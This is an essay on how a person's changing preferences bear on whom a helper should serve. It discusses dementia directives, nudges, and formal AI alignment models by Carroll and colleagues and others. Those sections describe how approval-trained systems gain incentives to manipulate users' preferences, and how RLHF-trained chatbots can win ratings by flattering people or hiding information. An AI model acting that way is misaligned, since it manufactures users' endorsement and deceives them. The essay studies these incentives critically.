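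An earlier self's sacrifices can moderate this. Pettigrew imagines Blandine, who for years gave up time with her friends to practise music, then suddenly stops caring about it and wants to study physics. He argues that because her years of disciplined work helped her win her university place, she may give her past values some weight, as a young woman might consider the wishes of a grandmother who had worked to educate her. If the young Russian gave up an army career to learn farming, and his older self now lives well on what he learned, the older man may owe something to the socialist who did the learning. But at 50 he still has to recognize this and decide how much weight to give it.

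On Pettigrew's view, Fernando should sign the agreement that commits part of his pension to charity. His retired self gets little weight because its values are far from his present ones, and it would get even less if they were further away. A future self can't prevail just by wanting the money more intensely. This sensibly protects Fernando. It would also protect the young Russian against his greedier later self, but once he was a landowner of 50, it would protect him equally well against the fanatic he used to be.

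Closeness also matters because a weighted sum can favour changing the person. Aneri is choosing between two jobs. She values conservation work at 6 and would continue to. She values police work at only 2, but if she joined the police she would come to value it at 18. If her future self has weight α, police work scores 2(1 − α) + 18α, which is more than conservation work's 6 whenever α is more than a quarter. Pettigrew notes that we accuse people of selling out when they swap their values for ones that are easier to satisfy, and he takes this as a reason to give less weight to selves whose values are far from one's own. He also considers giving no weight to selves with impermissible values, such as a former campaigner who has learned to like oppression. That would bring in a moral standard that does not come from any of the selves.

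If the Russian used the same equal weights all his life, he would get the same answer at 25 and at 50. Pettigrew objects that people would feel alienated from decisions made this way. The Russian is barely connected to the man he will be in fifty years, and if that man's values counted as much as his present ones, the verdict would seem to come from a stranger. Pettigrew accepts that changing weights can be expensive. Someone who prefers tickets for *Hamilton* in the morning and for *In the Heights* in the afternoon may pay for the first and then pay again to switch, when he could have had the second for nothing. Similarly, the Russian might pay one lawyer to draw up his document and another to cancel it. Pettigrew denies that this makes a person irrational. To call it a mistake, we would need a fixed standard for judging both choices, and when preferences change, he says, "we do not have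 that single perspective".

On this answer, most of the regress of times argument is correct. A whole life has no standpoint of its own. At each moment, the person considers their preferences at other times and decides how much weight to give them.

The wife isn't one of her husband's selves, so she has no connectedness to them that could determine her weights. If she uses his weights at 50, she mostly follows his present preference, and if she uses his weights at 25, she mostly follows his past one. Equal weights may suit her better than they suit him, because Pettigrew's worry about alienation applies to someone deciding about their own life. She would still have to decide how many selves to count and how to compare the strength of their values. Her reason for choosing equal weights would be fairness between the husband at 25 and the husband at 50, both of whom might reject the method.

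### When the later self can no longer judge

Pettigrew compares two people who ask for a priest as they are dying. Bill has always been an atheist and has taken pride in facing death without religion, but on his deathbed he is terrified. Pettigrew suspects that Bill's values haven't changed and that fear is tempting him to act against them. Brenda was an atheist until a visit to the Vatican, where Michelangelo's *Pietà* moved her so deeply that she converted. A car crash on the way home leaves her dying. Her values have changed, and Pettigrew thinks she may call the priest. Dementia raises a different problem, because a person may lose the ability to hold values, as distinct from the ability to want and enjoy things.

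Advance directives set out what medical treatment people want if they become unable to decide. Philosophers debating them often discuss Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom Andrew Firlik met as a medical student and described in *Margo's Logo* (1991). She enjoyed reading mysteries, although her place in the book seemed to jump around from day to day, and she repeatedly painted much the same picture. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that, before she became ill, Margo had signed a directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. Suppose she now catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would easily cure. Should her doctors treat her?

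Dworkin thought that respect for Margo required following her directive. He distinguished *experiential* interests, such as enjoying a sandwich or a game of tennis, from *critical* interests, which concern what makes someone's life good as a whole. A person who wants to be close to her children thinks her life would be worse without that closeness, even if she never noticed the loss. People may also care a great deal about how their lives end, because the ending affects the character of the whole. On Dworkin's view, Margo can no longer form opinions about what makes her life good as a whole, so she has not replaced her old ones, and they still determine what is good for her. He argued similarly that the point of autonomy is to let people shape their lives according to their own character and convictions, and that Margo's last decision of that sort remains in force because she has made no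 later one. He allowed that there might be other grounds for treating her, since it could seem unforgivable to let someone die who plainly enjoys her life.

This answers the regress of times, at least for Margo. Nobody has to rank two endorsing slices, because only the earlier Margo could endorse anything. But Dworkin gets this result by adding a test of capacity and the claim that the shape of a whole life matters more than the pleasures of its last years. Someone who rejected that claim would find the earlier Margo's authority less clear.

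Rebecca Dresser, a specialist in law and medical ethics, did reject it. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) she argued that many people take life as it comes and have no settled view of how their lives should end. Those who do sign directives may be wrong about what dementia will be like. A competent patient who refuses treatment can change her mind when she learns more, but Margo no longer can. Dresser also used Parfit's idea that weak psychological connections might make the patient a different person from the one who signed. Beck made a similar point about the Russian's land, but here the later self could lose her life. Dresser concluded that doctors and the law should protect the patient as she is now, because her life is still good for her.

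Dresser's point about learning is the most persuasive, because it applies even if Margo has been one person throughout. But it doesn't make the later Margo an authority, because she hasn't considered her present life and accepted it, as endorsement requires. Dresser's case for treating her rests on Margo's welfare rather than on her endorsement, and it would be just as strong if Margo had never had an opinion about anything.

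Agnieszka Jaworska questioned an assumption that Dworkin's argument needed, that someone who can't see her life as a whole can't have critical interests. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999) she argued that people can value something without any grasp of their whole life story. When someone merely desires a thing, losing the desire may not seem to matter. When she values it, she thinks it would be a mistake to stop caring, and she may feel pride or shame about how well she lives up to it. Jaworska drew on studies of people with Alzheimer's who still had attitudes like this. One of them, known as Dr B., took a psychologist's research project very seriously and saw helping with it as worthwhile work. Patients like him may need someone else to work out how to put their values into practice, but Jaworska held that they are still capable of autonomy to that extent. (The Stanford Encyclopedia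 of Philosophy lists her among the philosophers who think that what a person cares about makes up their point of view.)

If Jaworska is right, many patients in the earlier stages of dementia have critical interests of their own, and their present values may conflict with their directives. Both the earlier and the later self can then endorse something, and the regress of times returns. Jaworska gives priority to the present values of patients who can still hold them. That fits Dworkin's view that a competent person can revoke an earlier decision, but neither of them derives this priority from a standpoint above both selves. Margo's case is less clear, because she may have enjoyed painting without valuing it. Firlik's description doesn't settle whether she would have thought it a mistake to give it up.

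The Russian at 50 has no such impairment. Dworkin discussed a Jehovah's Witness who signs a refusal of blood transfusions, asks his doctors to hold him to it, and then pleads for a transfusion while still of sound mind. He thought respect for the man's autonomy did not require the doctors to ignore the plea. By the same reasoning, the Russian's wife has no duty to ignore her husband's request for the land. Under Dworkin's argument, the Russian's document would have the most authority if he developed severe dementia and began asking for the estate back without understanding what he had once wanted it for. It would have the least if he changed his mind while clear-headed, which is what he wrote it to guard against.

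## What happens when an AI is built to earn endorsement?

The Russian's wife only had to decide whether to serve her husband's earlier or later self. She had not caused his change from socialist to landowner. Other helpers can change the people they serve, and may bring about the approval they later use to defend their actions.

Writers on law and economics know this problem from debates about nudges. A nudge changes how options are presented, for example by making one the default, but leaves them all available. In their 2008 book *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein wrote that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". *Freedom, Transformative Experiences, Law, and Testimony* (Sunstein and Paul, 2024) connects this test with the liberal political tradition, because the test gives authority to the chooser's own judgement.

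The test works well when a nudge helps people get what they already want. According to Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, some people have clear preferences and need help acting on them, while others need help with self-control. The test runs into trouble when people would be content with the results of either of two opposite nudges, or when the nudge produces the preferences by which they later judge it. The blog post *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* quotes a critic of Sunstein on the case of Thomas, who is deciding whether to have an operation. Thomas will be happy with his decision whichever way his doctor nudges him, so any nudge that changes his mind makes him better off, as judged by himself. (The critic thinks it is a mistake to describe such a nudge as changing Thomas's preferences.)

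Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, conclude that the test gives no unique answer for transformative experiences. They think a measure of welfare might settle such cases, despite serious doubts about whether the lives can be compared. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, looks to his own weighted sum of a person's selves as a replacement test, but officials would have to find the weights. A plain-language post of the same name, *Nudging for Changing Selves*, adds that nudges are supposed to affect people's means and leave their ends alone. Someone who nudges a couple towards adopting a child can't keep to that limit, because adopting may change what the couple values.

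A *manufactured endorsement* comes from the same influence it is then used to justify. Rawls's patient gave one when she approved of her shock therapy only because she had received it. The final Alice also gave one, after her assistant soothed her until she stopped minding how she ate. Both women are sincere and may be thinking clearly.

A psychiatrist who wanted grateful patients would have to guess which treatments made people grateful, but training an AI system on approval removes much of that guesswork. The system tries many responses, people rate them, and the training procedure makes the well-rated kinds more likely. Ratings go up when the system does what people already want, but also when it changes their preferences to favour what it does. If developers record only the ratings, the procedure can strengthen either kind of behaviour, even if nobody intends the system to manipulate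 people.

### A model in which the judge can change

Carroll and colleagues start from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a system that acts step by step. It consists of the possible states of the world, the actions the system can take, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores every step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total score. The reward function represents what the person wants and never changes.

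Their own version, the Dynamic Reward Markov decision process, replaces that single function with a family of functions, R_θ. The label θ stands for the person's *cognitive state*, meaning everything about them that affects how they evaluate what happens. The following rule says how things change:

T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

It gives the probability of the next state of the world, s, and the person's next cognitive state, θ, given the present ones and the system's action, a. An action can therefore change the person as well as the world. Any cognitive state can also score any step, so a convert can score the day of his own conversion. (Cognitive states include beliefs and moods, so the model covers more than preference change in the strict sense. Carroll and colleagues doubt that current methods of learning what people want can separate these things.)

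For each θ, the value of a policy π is its expected total score over H steps, with that θ scoring all of them:

EU_θ(π) = E_π[Σ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)]

A cognitive state θ is *reachable* if at least one policy has some chance of putting the person in it. Normative ambiguity means that no single policy has the highest value for every reachable θ.

People change even without AI, so defining an AI's influence requires a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use a policy of doing nothing. They call the pattern of cognitive states over time under that policy the natural reward evolution. A policy influences the person if it makes that pattern more or less likely. An objective creates an *incentive* for influence when every policy that is best by that objective influences the person. Under this definition of influence, a system can influence someone by accident, and good teaching also counts as influence.

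Bob's scores of −100 and +100 for seeing conspiracy theories, before and after his conversion, have counterparts for being left alone, which are +10 and −100. The totals over three steps, if he starts out unconverted, are:

| Who scores the steps | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Unconverted Bob, all three | 30 | −300 |
| Converted Bob, all three | −300 | 300 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 30 | 100 |

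Over two steps the last row would read 20 and 0, so converting him would not yet pay.

Carroll and colleagues argue that replacing Bob's −100 with a much larger penalty doesn't settle the conflict, even if he really dreads becoming a believer. If the unconverted Bob may raise his number until he wins, the converted Bob may do the same, and neither ever has to stop. Treating θ as one more fact about the world and going back to a single reward function doesn't help either, because someone would still have to decide which θ to use to score each step.

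The other main example adapts Parfit's story about wanting to be a poet. Derek's greatest ambition is to write poetry, even if it doesn't make him happy, but he never gets round to it. His assistant could motivate him to start. If it does, he will hate the life and score it at −10 per step.

### Whose evaluation should the system maximize?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose. The main difference between them is who does the scoring.

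| Objective | Who scores each step | Best policy for Bob | Best policy for Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Leave alone | Push into poetry |
| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | Convert | Push into poetry until the last step |
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at that step | Convert | Leave alone |
| Myopic reward | The same, but the system ignores all later steps | Leave alone | Push into poetry |
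| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that step, but the system may not influence them | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been without the system | Leave alone | Push into poetry |
| Privileged reward | One cognitive state that the designer trusts | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every reachable cognitive state | Leave alone | Leave alone |

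Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD give an acceptable answer for both men whatever the designer believes, and in both cases the answer is to do nothing.

Final reward is the objective closest to asking for endorsement, and people often defend it by arguing that hindsight is wiser. It is also the most open to manufactured endorsement. Bob's system would convert him even in a single step, because the converted Bob scores that step at +100. Under final reward, the best policy for Derek is to push him into poetry at every step except the last, then let him drop it. He then longs to be a poet again, so he looks back with approval on years that were miserable to live through. Carroll and colleagues think that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots on people's comparisons of the chatbots' answers, resembles final reward because people compare the answers after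 reading them. A chatbot can win such comparisons by flattering people or hiding information from them.

Asking the person at the start avoids this, but as shown earlier, it keeps a converted Bob supplied with conspiracy theories. It can also change people in ways its defenders don't expect. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. If his assistant maximizes his initial reward, it will make him anxious about dehydration until he aims for three. He then drinks the two units he originally wanted and worries about the third. His initial self scores this at 0, better than the −1 he started with, while his new self scores it at −5.

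Real-time reward can favor changing a person, even though it sounds fairer because each self scores its own moments. Carroll and colleagues consider simple cases with two reward functions, where one action changes the person permanently and nothing happens by chance. They prove that if the changed person can have a higher long-run average score than the unchanged one, the best policy over a long enough period is to change them. However much reward is lost in making the change, it is lost only once, while the gain accumulates at every later step. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which real-time reward favors an action that neither self wants. The person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 in one state, and inaction at 25 and influence at 20 in the other. Both selves prefer inaction, but influence keeps the person in the state with the higher scores, so the best policy under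 real-time reward is to influence them at every step but the last.

Making the system short-sighted removes its incentive to change people for the sake of later reward, but not every incentive to change them. A news feed optimized only for the next click will serve clickbait, even though its readers later become disillusioned and enjoy it less. A feed optimized for real-time reward over a longer period would avoid clickbait because of that later drop in enjoyment.

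Natural shifts reward evaluates an AI by the preferences its users would have developed without it. It does not aim to improve anyone's outlook beyond what would have happened anyway, and it can still be harmful, since Derek would have gone on wanting to be a poet without his assistant. Constrained real-time reward rules out influence altogether, which would probably make a tutor useless. Privileged reward, of which Carroll and colleagues treat coherent extrapolated volition as a version, works if the designer has picked the right preferences to judge by, but the Russian's wife faces the same problem of how to pick them.

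### When every possible self must approve

ParetoUD is designed to avoid choosing between a person's selves. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* (UD) if every reachable self values it at least as highly as doing nothing. From these policies, ParetoUD keeps the Pareto efficient ones, meaning that no other UD policy is better for one self without being worse for another. It is the only one of the eight objectives that guarantees a result no worse than inaction by every reachable self's standards.

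The rule can recommend action. Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and the undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome. The rule therefore allows the assistant to encourage either career, without favoring one. But in four of the five examples for which Carroll and colleagues list the best policies under every objective, ParetoUD recommends the default. The exception is Charlie, whom the assistant may worry into drinking more water. Every self he could become would judge two units of water closer to the target than one, and none would count the loss of his peace of mind against the change.

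Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is often too cautious. They suggest that designers should consider whether to build a system at all if it can do nothing that all its users' possible selves would welcome. That seems too strong as general advice, since a single unattractive self can block a policy even if nobody will ever become that person. The examples are deliberately simple, so they can't show how often the objectives would fail in practice. But the model assumes that designers know every reward function and how each one changes. Real designers would have to settle the same disagreements with much less information.

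### The same numbers told as manipulation and as teaching

An invented example shows how the objectives apply to endorsement itself. A hundred people tell an assistant that they want to leave secure jobs for work they would enjoy more. If it helps with their applications, 70 of them later endorse what it did. It could instead steer their reflection by choosing which accurate memories and comparisons to bring up whenever they discuss the decision, until they conclude that they would rather stay. In that case, 95 later endorse what it did, though only 10 would have approved if it had described the plan beforehand.

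| Who judges (number approving, out of 100) | Serving | Steering | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users at the start | 100 | 10 | 50 |
| Users later, without steering | 70 | 10 | 50 |
| Users later, after steering | 20 | 95 | 50 |

Some of the objectives need figures that the story doesn't mention, so those figures are assumptions. Two further assumptions are that helping people with applications doesn't change how their preferences develop, and that each row counts as a single judge.

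The assistant steers under final reward, where steering scores 95 and serving 70, and serves under initial reward, where serving scores 100 and steering 10. Under real-time reward, its choice depends on how long it expects to be in use. Suppose that users rate it monthly and that steering changes them after the first rating. Serving then earns 100 in the first month and 70 in each later month, while steering earns 10 and then 95. Serving is ahead by 310 to 295 after four months, but steering is ahead by 390 to 380 after five. A myopic assistant serves because it counts only the first month's reward. The assistant also serves under natural shifts reward, because users who have not been steered never rate steering above 10. Constrained real-time reward rules out steering as a form of influence. Privileged reward favors the option preferred by whichever users the designer trusts.

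ParetoUD permits neither steering nor serving. Users at the start prefer the assistant doing nothing to steering, and the steered users would have preferred it doing nothing to serving. The steered users' preference rules out serving even if the assistant never steers anyone, because they are still people it could produce.

Most readers will probably think the assistant should serve. Now suppose the hundred people are students who ask a tutor to drill them for a literature exam. If she does, 70 endorse it afterwards. She could instead choose poems and questions, all of them fair, that lead her students to care about reading for its own sake. Afterwards 95 endorse this, although only 10 would have agreed to it at the start. If the other numbers also stay the same, each objective ranks the two options as before. Initial reward therefore favors drilling, even though the other approach would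 teach the students to love books.

Measuring how much of the endorsement the influence caused doesn't distinguish steering from teaching. Ten of the unsteered users approve of steering and 95 of the steered ones do, so the steering accounts for 85 of the 95 endorsements. The teaching also accounts for 85 of the students' endorsements.

Carroll and colleagues make a similar point with a variant of Bob's story. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch, and her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. When she is tired she doesn't want it to, but once she is energized she wishes it always would. The payoffs are the same as Bob's, yet many people who would leave Bob alone would nudge Diana. Carroll and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to determine the right choice from the mathematical structure alone. A critic could object that the numbers are incomplete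 and that a better model would include whatever makes the two cases different. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument partly depends on the numbers being incomplete, but think designers would find it very hard to elicit everything relevant. The critic is surely right that something is missing, since the numbers don't include how the assistant or the tutor brought about the change, but if that is what matters, counting endorsements won't capture it either.

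### Limits on influence

More recent formal work adds limits of this kind. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) extend the model by separating people's beliefs from their preferences, and an AI system's actions from the way its designers set up the interaction. They criticize ParetoUD because doing nothing always passes its test, so in practice the rule would often recommend doing nothing. This criticism isn't quite right, because in Taylor's case the rule rejects inaction once it finds something better. The problem is that other options rarely pass the test.

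They would instead let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within certain limits. It should avoid setting someone's short-term wants against their longer-term values, avoid making their factual beliefs less accurate, and keep their options open when it is unsure what they want. Another limit, which they call reflective endorsement, has the form:

D(τ; θ_T) < ε

Here τ is the whole course of events, θ_T is the person's preference state at the end, and D measures how dissatisfied the person in that state would be with what happened. The dissatisfaction must stay below a tolerance, ε.

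This limit has the same weakness as final reward because the final self judges the outcome. Suppose designers applied it to the job-seekers as a group, allowed up to 10 per cent of them to be dissatisfied, and counted everyone who fails to endorse the outcome as dissatisfied. Steering would meet the limit because only 5 per cent would be dissatisfied, while serving would exceed it with 30 per cent.

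Kanwal and Tran guard against this separately by limiting the system's influence. They compare the preferences that people can be expected to have under the system with those they would have under a baseline policy, and cap both the total difference and the difference at any one time. A strict enough cap would block the steering. But with a 10 per cent tolerance for dissatisfaction, serving would still fail the endorsement test, so the assistant could do neither. If the designers raised the tolerance above 30 per cent, serving and steering would both pass the test, and only the cap would determine whether the assistant could steer.

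The cap in turn depends on the baseline. The tutor's influence on her students would look large compared with no teaching, but ordinary compared with another good tutor's. For education, Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right comparison may be a human tutor. They also concede that no intervention is an inadequate baseline when people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. They present these as moral choices that their framework makes explicit, which is fair, but a designer still has to make the choices.

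An assistant can also influence people by being faithful to them. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, build on Kanwal and Tran's work to model whole populations, in which everyone has a personal assistant. The assistant keeps a model, M, of its user's values, V, and the two affect each other:

M(t+1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t)

AI-caused change in V = α(M(t) − V(t))

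The parameter λ sets how quickly the assistant updates its model of the user's values, and α sets how strongly its behaviour pulls the user towards that model. Suppose a user's values move from 0 to 1 while the model is still at 0. If α is 0.5 and λ is 0.1, the assistant's next step pulls the user back to 0.5, while its model moves only to 0.1. In trying to serve the values it learned, the assistant draws the user back towards them.

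Tomašev and colleagues find that keeping α fixed can lock people into values that no longer suit their circumstances, and that assistants which adapt may avoid this. In their model, people's use of an assistant depends on how closely it matches their values, so they may keep relying on it while both fall out of step with the world around them. Heavy use would then be poor evidence that the assistant was serving them well. The pull towards old values is an assumption of the model, however, so the simulations show what would follow from it and not how strong it is. The model also scores values by how well they fit the social environment. By that standard, the young Russian's socialism would have been a mistake wherever landowners set the norms. (Tomašev and colleagues say that they make no prescriptive ethical claims.)

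### Preferences about changing

Designers set the limits that Kanwal and Tran call "meta-preferences", but people also have preferences about how they themselves change, as Giang did when he wished he valued frivolity a little more. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can express such preferences only indirectly, because a reward function can score a system's action and the resulting state of the world, but not the change from one reward function to another. They suggest that letting it score that change might capture more clearly whether an influence is legitimate.

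One simple way to do this, which is not part of their paper, is to add a term M for the change itself (a different M from the assistant's model above):

V_j = Σ [R_j(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + M_j(θₜ, θₜ₊₁)]

V_j is the total value of a course of events according to self j, and M_j(θₜ, θₜ₊₁) is how much self j likes or dislikes the person changing from θₜ to θₜ₊₁. M_j is zero when the person doesn't change.

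The addition can distinguish Diana's case from Bob's, which the original numbers couldn't. Suppose the tired Diana hates being nudged but would love to become energetic, and scores that change at +400. Over three steps, constant nudging is now worth −300 + 400 = 100 to her, compared with 30 for being left on the couch. If the energized Diana also welcomes the change, both selves want the trainer to nudge her, and even ParetoUD allows it. Now suppose the unconverted Bob scores his conversion at −400 and the converted Bob scores it at +400. Bob's two selves then disagree more than they did before.

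The designer still has to choose which self the term's subscript refers to, though. If Bob scores the conversion by the preferences he has when it happens, converting him no longer yields the higher real-time reward after three steps. It does after seven, with 100 for converting him and 70 for leaving him alone, because years of later satisfaction outweigh his objection. The designer could instead give the unconverted Bob an absolute veto, but the same rule would let a Bob who started out as a believer veto ever changing his mind, and would let 90 of the hundred students veto their education.

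The problem is worse if the converted Bob does the scoring. The conversion produced his +400, which adds a manufactured endorsement of being changed to his manufactured endorsement of what he now watches. Requiring all his possible selves to agree would bring back ParetoUD. If the designer added a further term for preferences about which meta-preferences to have, some self would have to hold those preferences too.

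The term is still useful when a person's earlier and later selves agree. In the invented example, 10 of the hundred students approve of the tutor's plan beforehand and 95 endorse it afterwards, so at least 5 do both. She can teach those students to love reading with their approval both before and after. For the 90 who would have refused, she has to decide whether any later gratitude counts. The Russian is in the same position as those 90, except that nobody has set out to change him. He would score the change from socialist to landowner far below zero at 25 and well above zero at 50.

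## What is the evidence that influence can produce its own endorsement?

Bob and the hundred job-seekers exist only in examples, so their approval ratings show what could happen and not what does. Evidence about real people and real systems bears on three separate claims:

1. People come to endorse things that others chose for them or did to them.
2. Conversations with AI change judgements that people then treat as their own.
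3. Systems trained on approval learn to influence the people who give it.

Each could be true without the others. A chatbot might learn to flatter its users, for example, without changing what any of them wants.

Reflective endorsement is also hard to measure, and most researchers measure something simpler. They may record attitudes (such as agreement with a statement), approval (such as a thumbs-up), or compliance (doing what someone suggested). All three can change without the person ever asking themselves whether they accept the change.

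### Defending a choice one never made

*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues in which participants saw pairs of photographs of women's faces and picked the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials, the experimenters then showed participants the face they had picked and asked them to explain their choice. On a few of these trials, the experimenters secretly swapped the photographs and showed the rejected face instead. Most of the time, participants did not notice and explained why they had picked that face. Researchers call this *choice blindness*. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that the reasons people gave for swapped and genuine choices did not differ significantly in certainty, specificity or emotionality.

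Few people have a settled preference between two strangers' faces, so the finding might not extend to anything they care about. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the same trick with moral opinions. They approached 160 people walking through a park and gave each a clipboard with 12 statements to rate from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, and the rest rated current issues, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email on a large scale to combat crime and terrorism.

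The statements on the first page were on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants folded the page over, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed a new set of statements, two of which reversed the meaning of the originals. The ratings stayed in place, so someone who had agreed that such surveillance should be forbidden now appeared, in their own handwriting, to have agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter asked them to read the statement aloud and explain their answer.

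Sixty-nine per cent of participants accepted at least one of the two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes before. The unnoticed reversals moved ratings by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale, and even when the original rating was at the extreme, almost a third of reversals passed without comment. People who thought of themselves as having strong moral opinions were no better at noticing, although people were more likely to notice when they felt strongly about the particular statement. Some may have gone along with the reversal out of politeness. Hall and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling participants that nobody would judge their opinions, and by giving them several chances afterwards to say that something had seemed wrong.

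This comes close to measuring reflective endorsement, since participants considered a view, accepted it as theirs and defended it. But they had only just encountered the view, and their answers had no consequences. The result is most problematic for a helper who follows Watson and looks for a person's values in the reasons they give when calm. The participants were calm, and a listener who heard only their arguments would often have mistaken the planted view for their original one.

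The change can also outlast the conversation. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) ran two experiments of this kind on political issues, the first with 140 participants. They concluded that attitudes shifted because participants had false beliefs about their own earlier answers and had *confabulated*, or sincerely made up reasons for a choice they never made. *Lasting Political Attitude Change Induced by False Feedback About Own Survey Responses* reports a related experiment in which the changes were still there at a second session about a week later. They were clearest in participants who had been free to explain themselves at length.

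If that is right, thinking up reasons for the planted view helped it last. This is a concern for anyone who hopes to correct for influence by asking people to think again, because they may start from the view that the influence produced. However, an attitude rating a week later doesn't show whether the person would keep the attitude after learning about the slip of paper.

The evidence that choosing something makes people like it more is weaker. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* describes an experiment by Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan in which participants believed they were choosing between options shown too briefly to see, although there were no real options. They later gave higher ratings to whatever they had "chosen", but only if they thought that they, and not a computer, had made the choice. *Relation between choice-induced preference change and depression* reports a test for a similar effect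 with pictures of landscapes, which found no significant difference between the chosen and rejected pictures among 44 participants. The paper describes the effect as small anyway.

*Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* discusses a different problem with experiments that let people choose freely. Suppose someone rates two pictures equally, though they like the left one slightly more. They choose the left one and later rate it higher. The experimenter may conclude that choosing it changed their preference, when the choice only revealed a preference that the first rating had missed. Choice blindness experiments largely avoid this problem because people end up defending the option they turned down.

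### Patients who later agree that they needed hospital

Unlike the people in the park, who never knew that anyone had influenced them, patients whom doctors commit to a psychiatric hospital usually do know. A common defence of commitment, which the psychiatrist Alan Stone named the "thank you" theory, is that patients who refuse treatment will be grateful afterwards that someone overruled them. This is an institutional version of "you'll be glad I did it", so Harman's argument that later gladness doesn't make a choice right applies here too. But researchers can test whether patients do become grateful.

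*Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* reports interviews with 433 patients within two days of their arrival at one of two American hospitals, and second interviews with 270 of them about a month after they left. Of those 270, 64 had said at first that they did not need to be in hospital, and 33 of the 64 (52 per cent) later said that they had needed it. Only 9 of the 198 who had originally thought they needed hospital changed their minds.

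The patients might simply have been in a better mood by then and inclined to say kinder things about everything. The researchers checked this by comparing other answers from the two interviews. Patients' ratings of how much others had coerced them, and of how fairly staff had treated them, barely changed. So the new belief about needing hospital seems to have been a change on that particular question. (The researchers could not rule out that some patients had been ambivalent all along and felt more able to admit it once nobody was pressing them.)

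The 52 per cent figure includes people who denied needing hospital but went in voluntarily. Among patients who arrived under a legal order and denied needing hospital, 61 per cent still denied it afterwards. Among patients who had denied needing hospital, 44 per cent of those who felt coerced changed their minds, compared with 72 per cent of those who did not feel coerced. Coerced patients did not seem grateful, even when they had concluded that they needed the treatment.

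The thank-you theory conflates two different judgements, "I needed to be in hospital" and "you were right to force me". Similarly, the Russian might decide at 75 that the peasants should have had the land and still resent his wife for refusing him at 50.

Larger studies in other countries also find that many patients come to approve of their admission and many don't. McLaughlin, Giacco and Priebe (2016), in *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes*, analysed data on 2,030 involuntary patients in ten European countries. Three months after admission, 1,353 of them rated their admission from 0 (entirely wrong) to 10 (entirely right), and 62.6 per cent gave a rating above the midpoint. Among patients who had been medicated by force, 57.7 per cent did so, against 64.6 per cent of the rest, and the association remained after adjusting for symptoms,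 diagnosis and country. A third of the patients weren't interviewed at three months, and they may well have included some of the angriest.

Patients' answers also depend on how the question is worded. *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users* reports that two thirds of patients at two South African hospitals recognized on leaving that they had needed to be there, but only a little over a third said they were pleased about it. *Coercion in psychiatric care* cites a review in which between 33 and 81 per cent of patients, depending on the study, thought their admission had been justified or the treatment had helped. It also cites a study in which 51 per cent of committed patients reported having been violated as a person.

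These retrospective judgements are closer to reflective endorsement than a survey rating is, because the patients were looking back on something important after weeks or months. They don't show whether the hospital produced the endorsement, because none of the studies could compare committed patients with similar people whom doctors had left alone. A patient who recovers from a psychotic episode may only have regained the judgement that the illness took away, in which case their approval resembles the recovered addict's. Another patient may have learned to agree with doctors, and counting approvals doesn't distinguish between the two.

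The hospital studies suggest that force is a poor way to produce endorsement, since the patients who experienced most of it approved least. The people in the park had not been forced, so they had no resentment to overcome. The two kinds of study are too different for a firm comparison, but an AI assistant's influence is more like that in the park study, because its users have normally chosen to use it.

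### How much people change when nobody influences them

Anyone who claims that an AI changed a person's judgement also needs to know how often such judgements change without an AI's influence. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight respects, including how many children depended on them, how many years of life they would gain, how much they used to drink and whether they had committed violent crimes. Participants made 60 comparisons in each of up to five sessions, over up to two weeks. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session, with the details in a new order so that people would not recognize them.

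The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed attention checks. They departed from their own usual answer between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the comparison. They were least consistent when the considerations conflicted, which is also when people are most likely to ask for advice.

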